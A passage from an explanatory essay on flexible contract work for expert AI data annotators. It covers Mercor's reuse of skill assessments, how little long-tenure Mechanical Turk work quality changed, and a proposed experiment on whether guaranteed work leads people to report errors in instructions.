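Defenders of flexible hiring reply that it reaches people who would never take a permanent annotation job. Two thousand practising doctors who each work two hours a week supply as many hours as 100 full-time employees, can cover many more specialties, and keep up with current practice. Some of Mercor's contractors told the columnist in Advisor Perspectives that the pay was excellent, so the work suits some experts.

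Vendors can also preserve some experience between projects. According to Contrary Research, Mercor reuses the assessments people have passed, so a physician who has passed a test of diagnostic reasoning doesn't have to retake it for every project. However, this doesn't teach the physician a new project's guidelines or a new model's typical mistakes. Experience may also matter less for simple work, since *A Glimpse Far into the Future* found that the quality of long-term Mechanical Turk workers' work stayed about the same.

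Both sides can be right, because flexible hours don't require sudden cancellations or unpaid training. A vendor could let a doctor work two hours a week, invite her back for similar projects and give her a way to report problems without risking her place. None of these studies compares how often people report problems under different contracts. A vendor could test this by putting the same mistake in the instructions for two groups, one with guaranteed work and one without, and counting how many people in each group report it.
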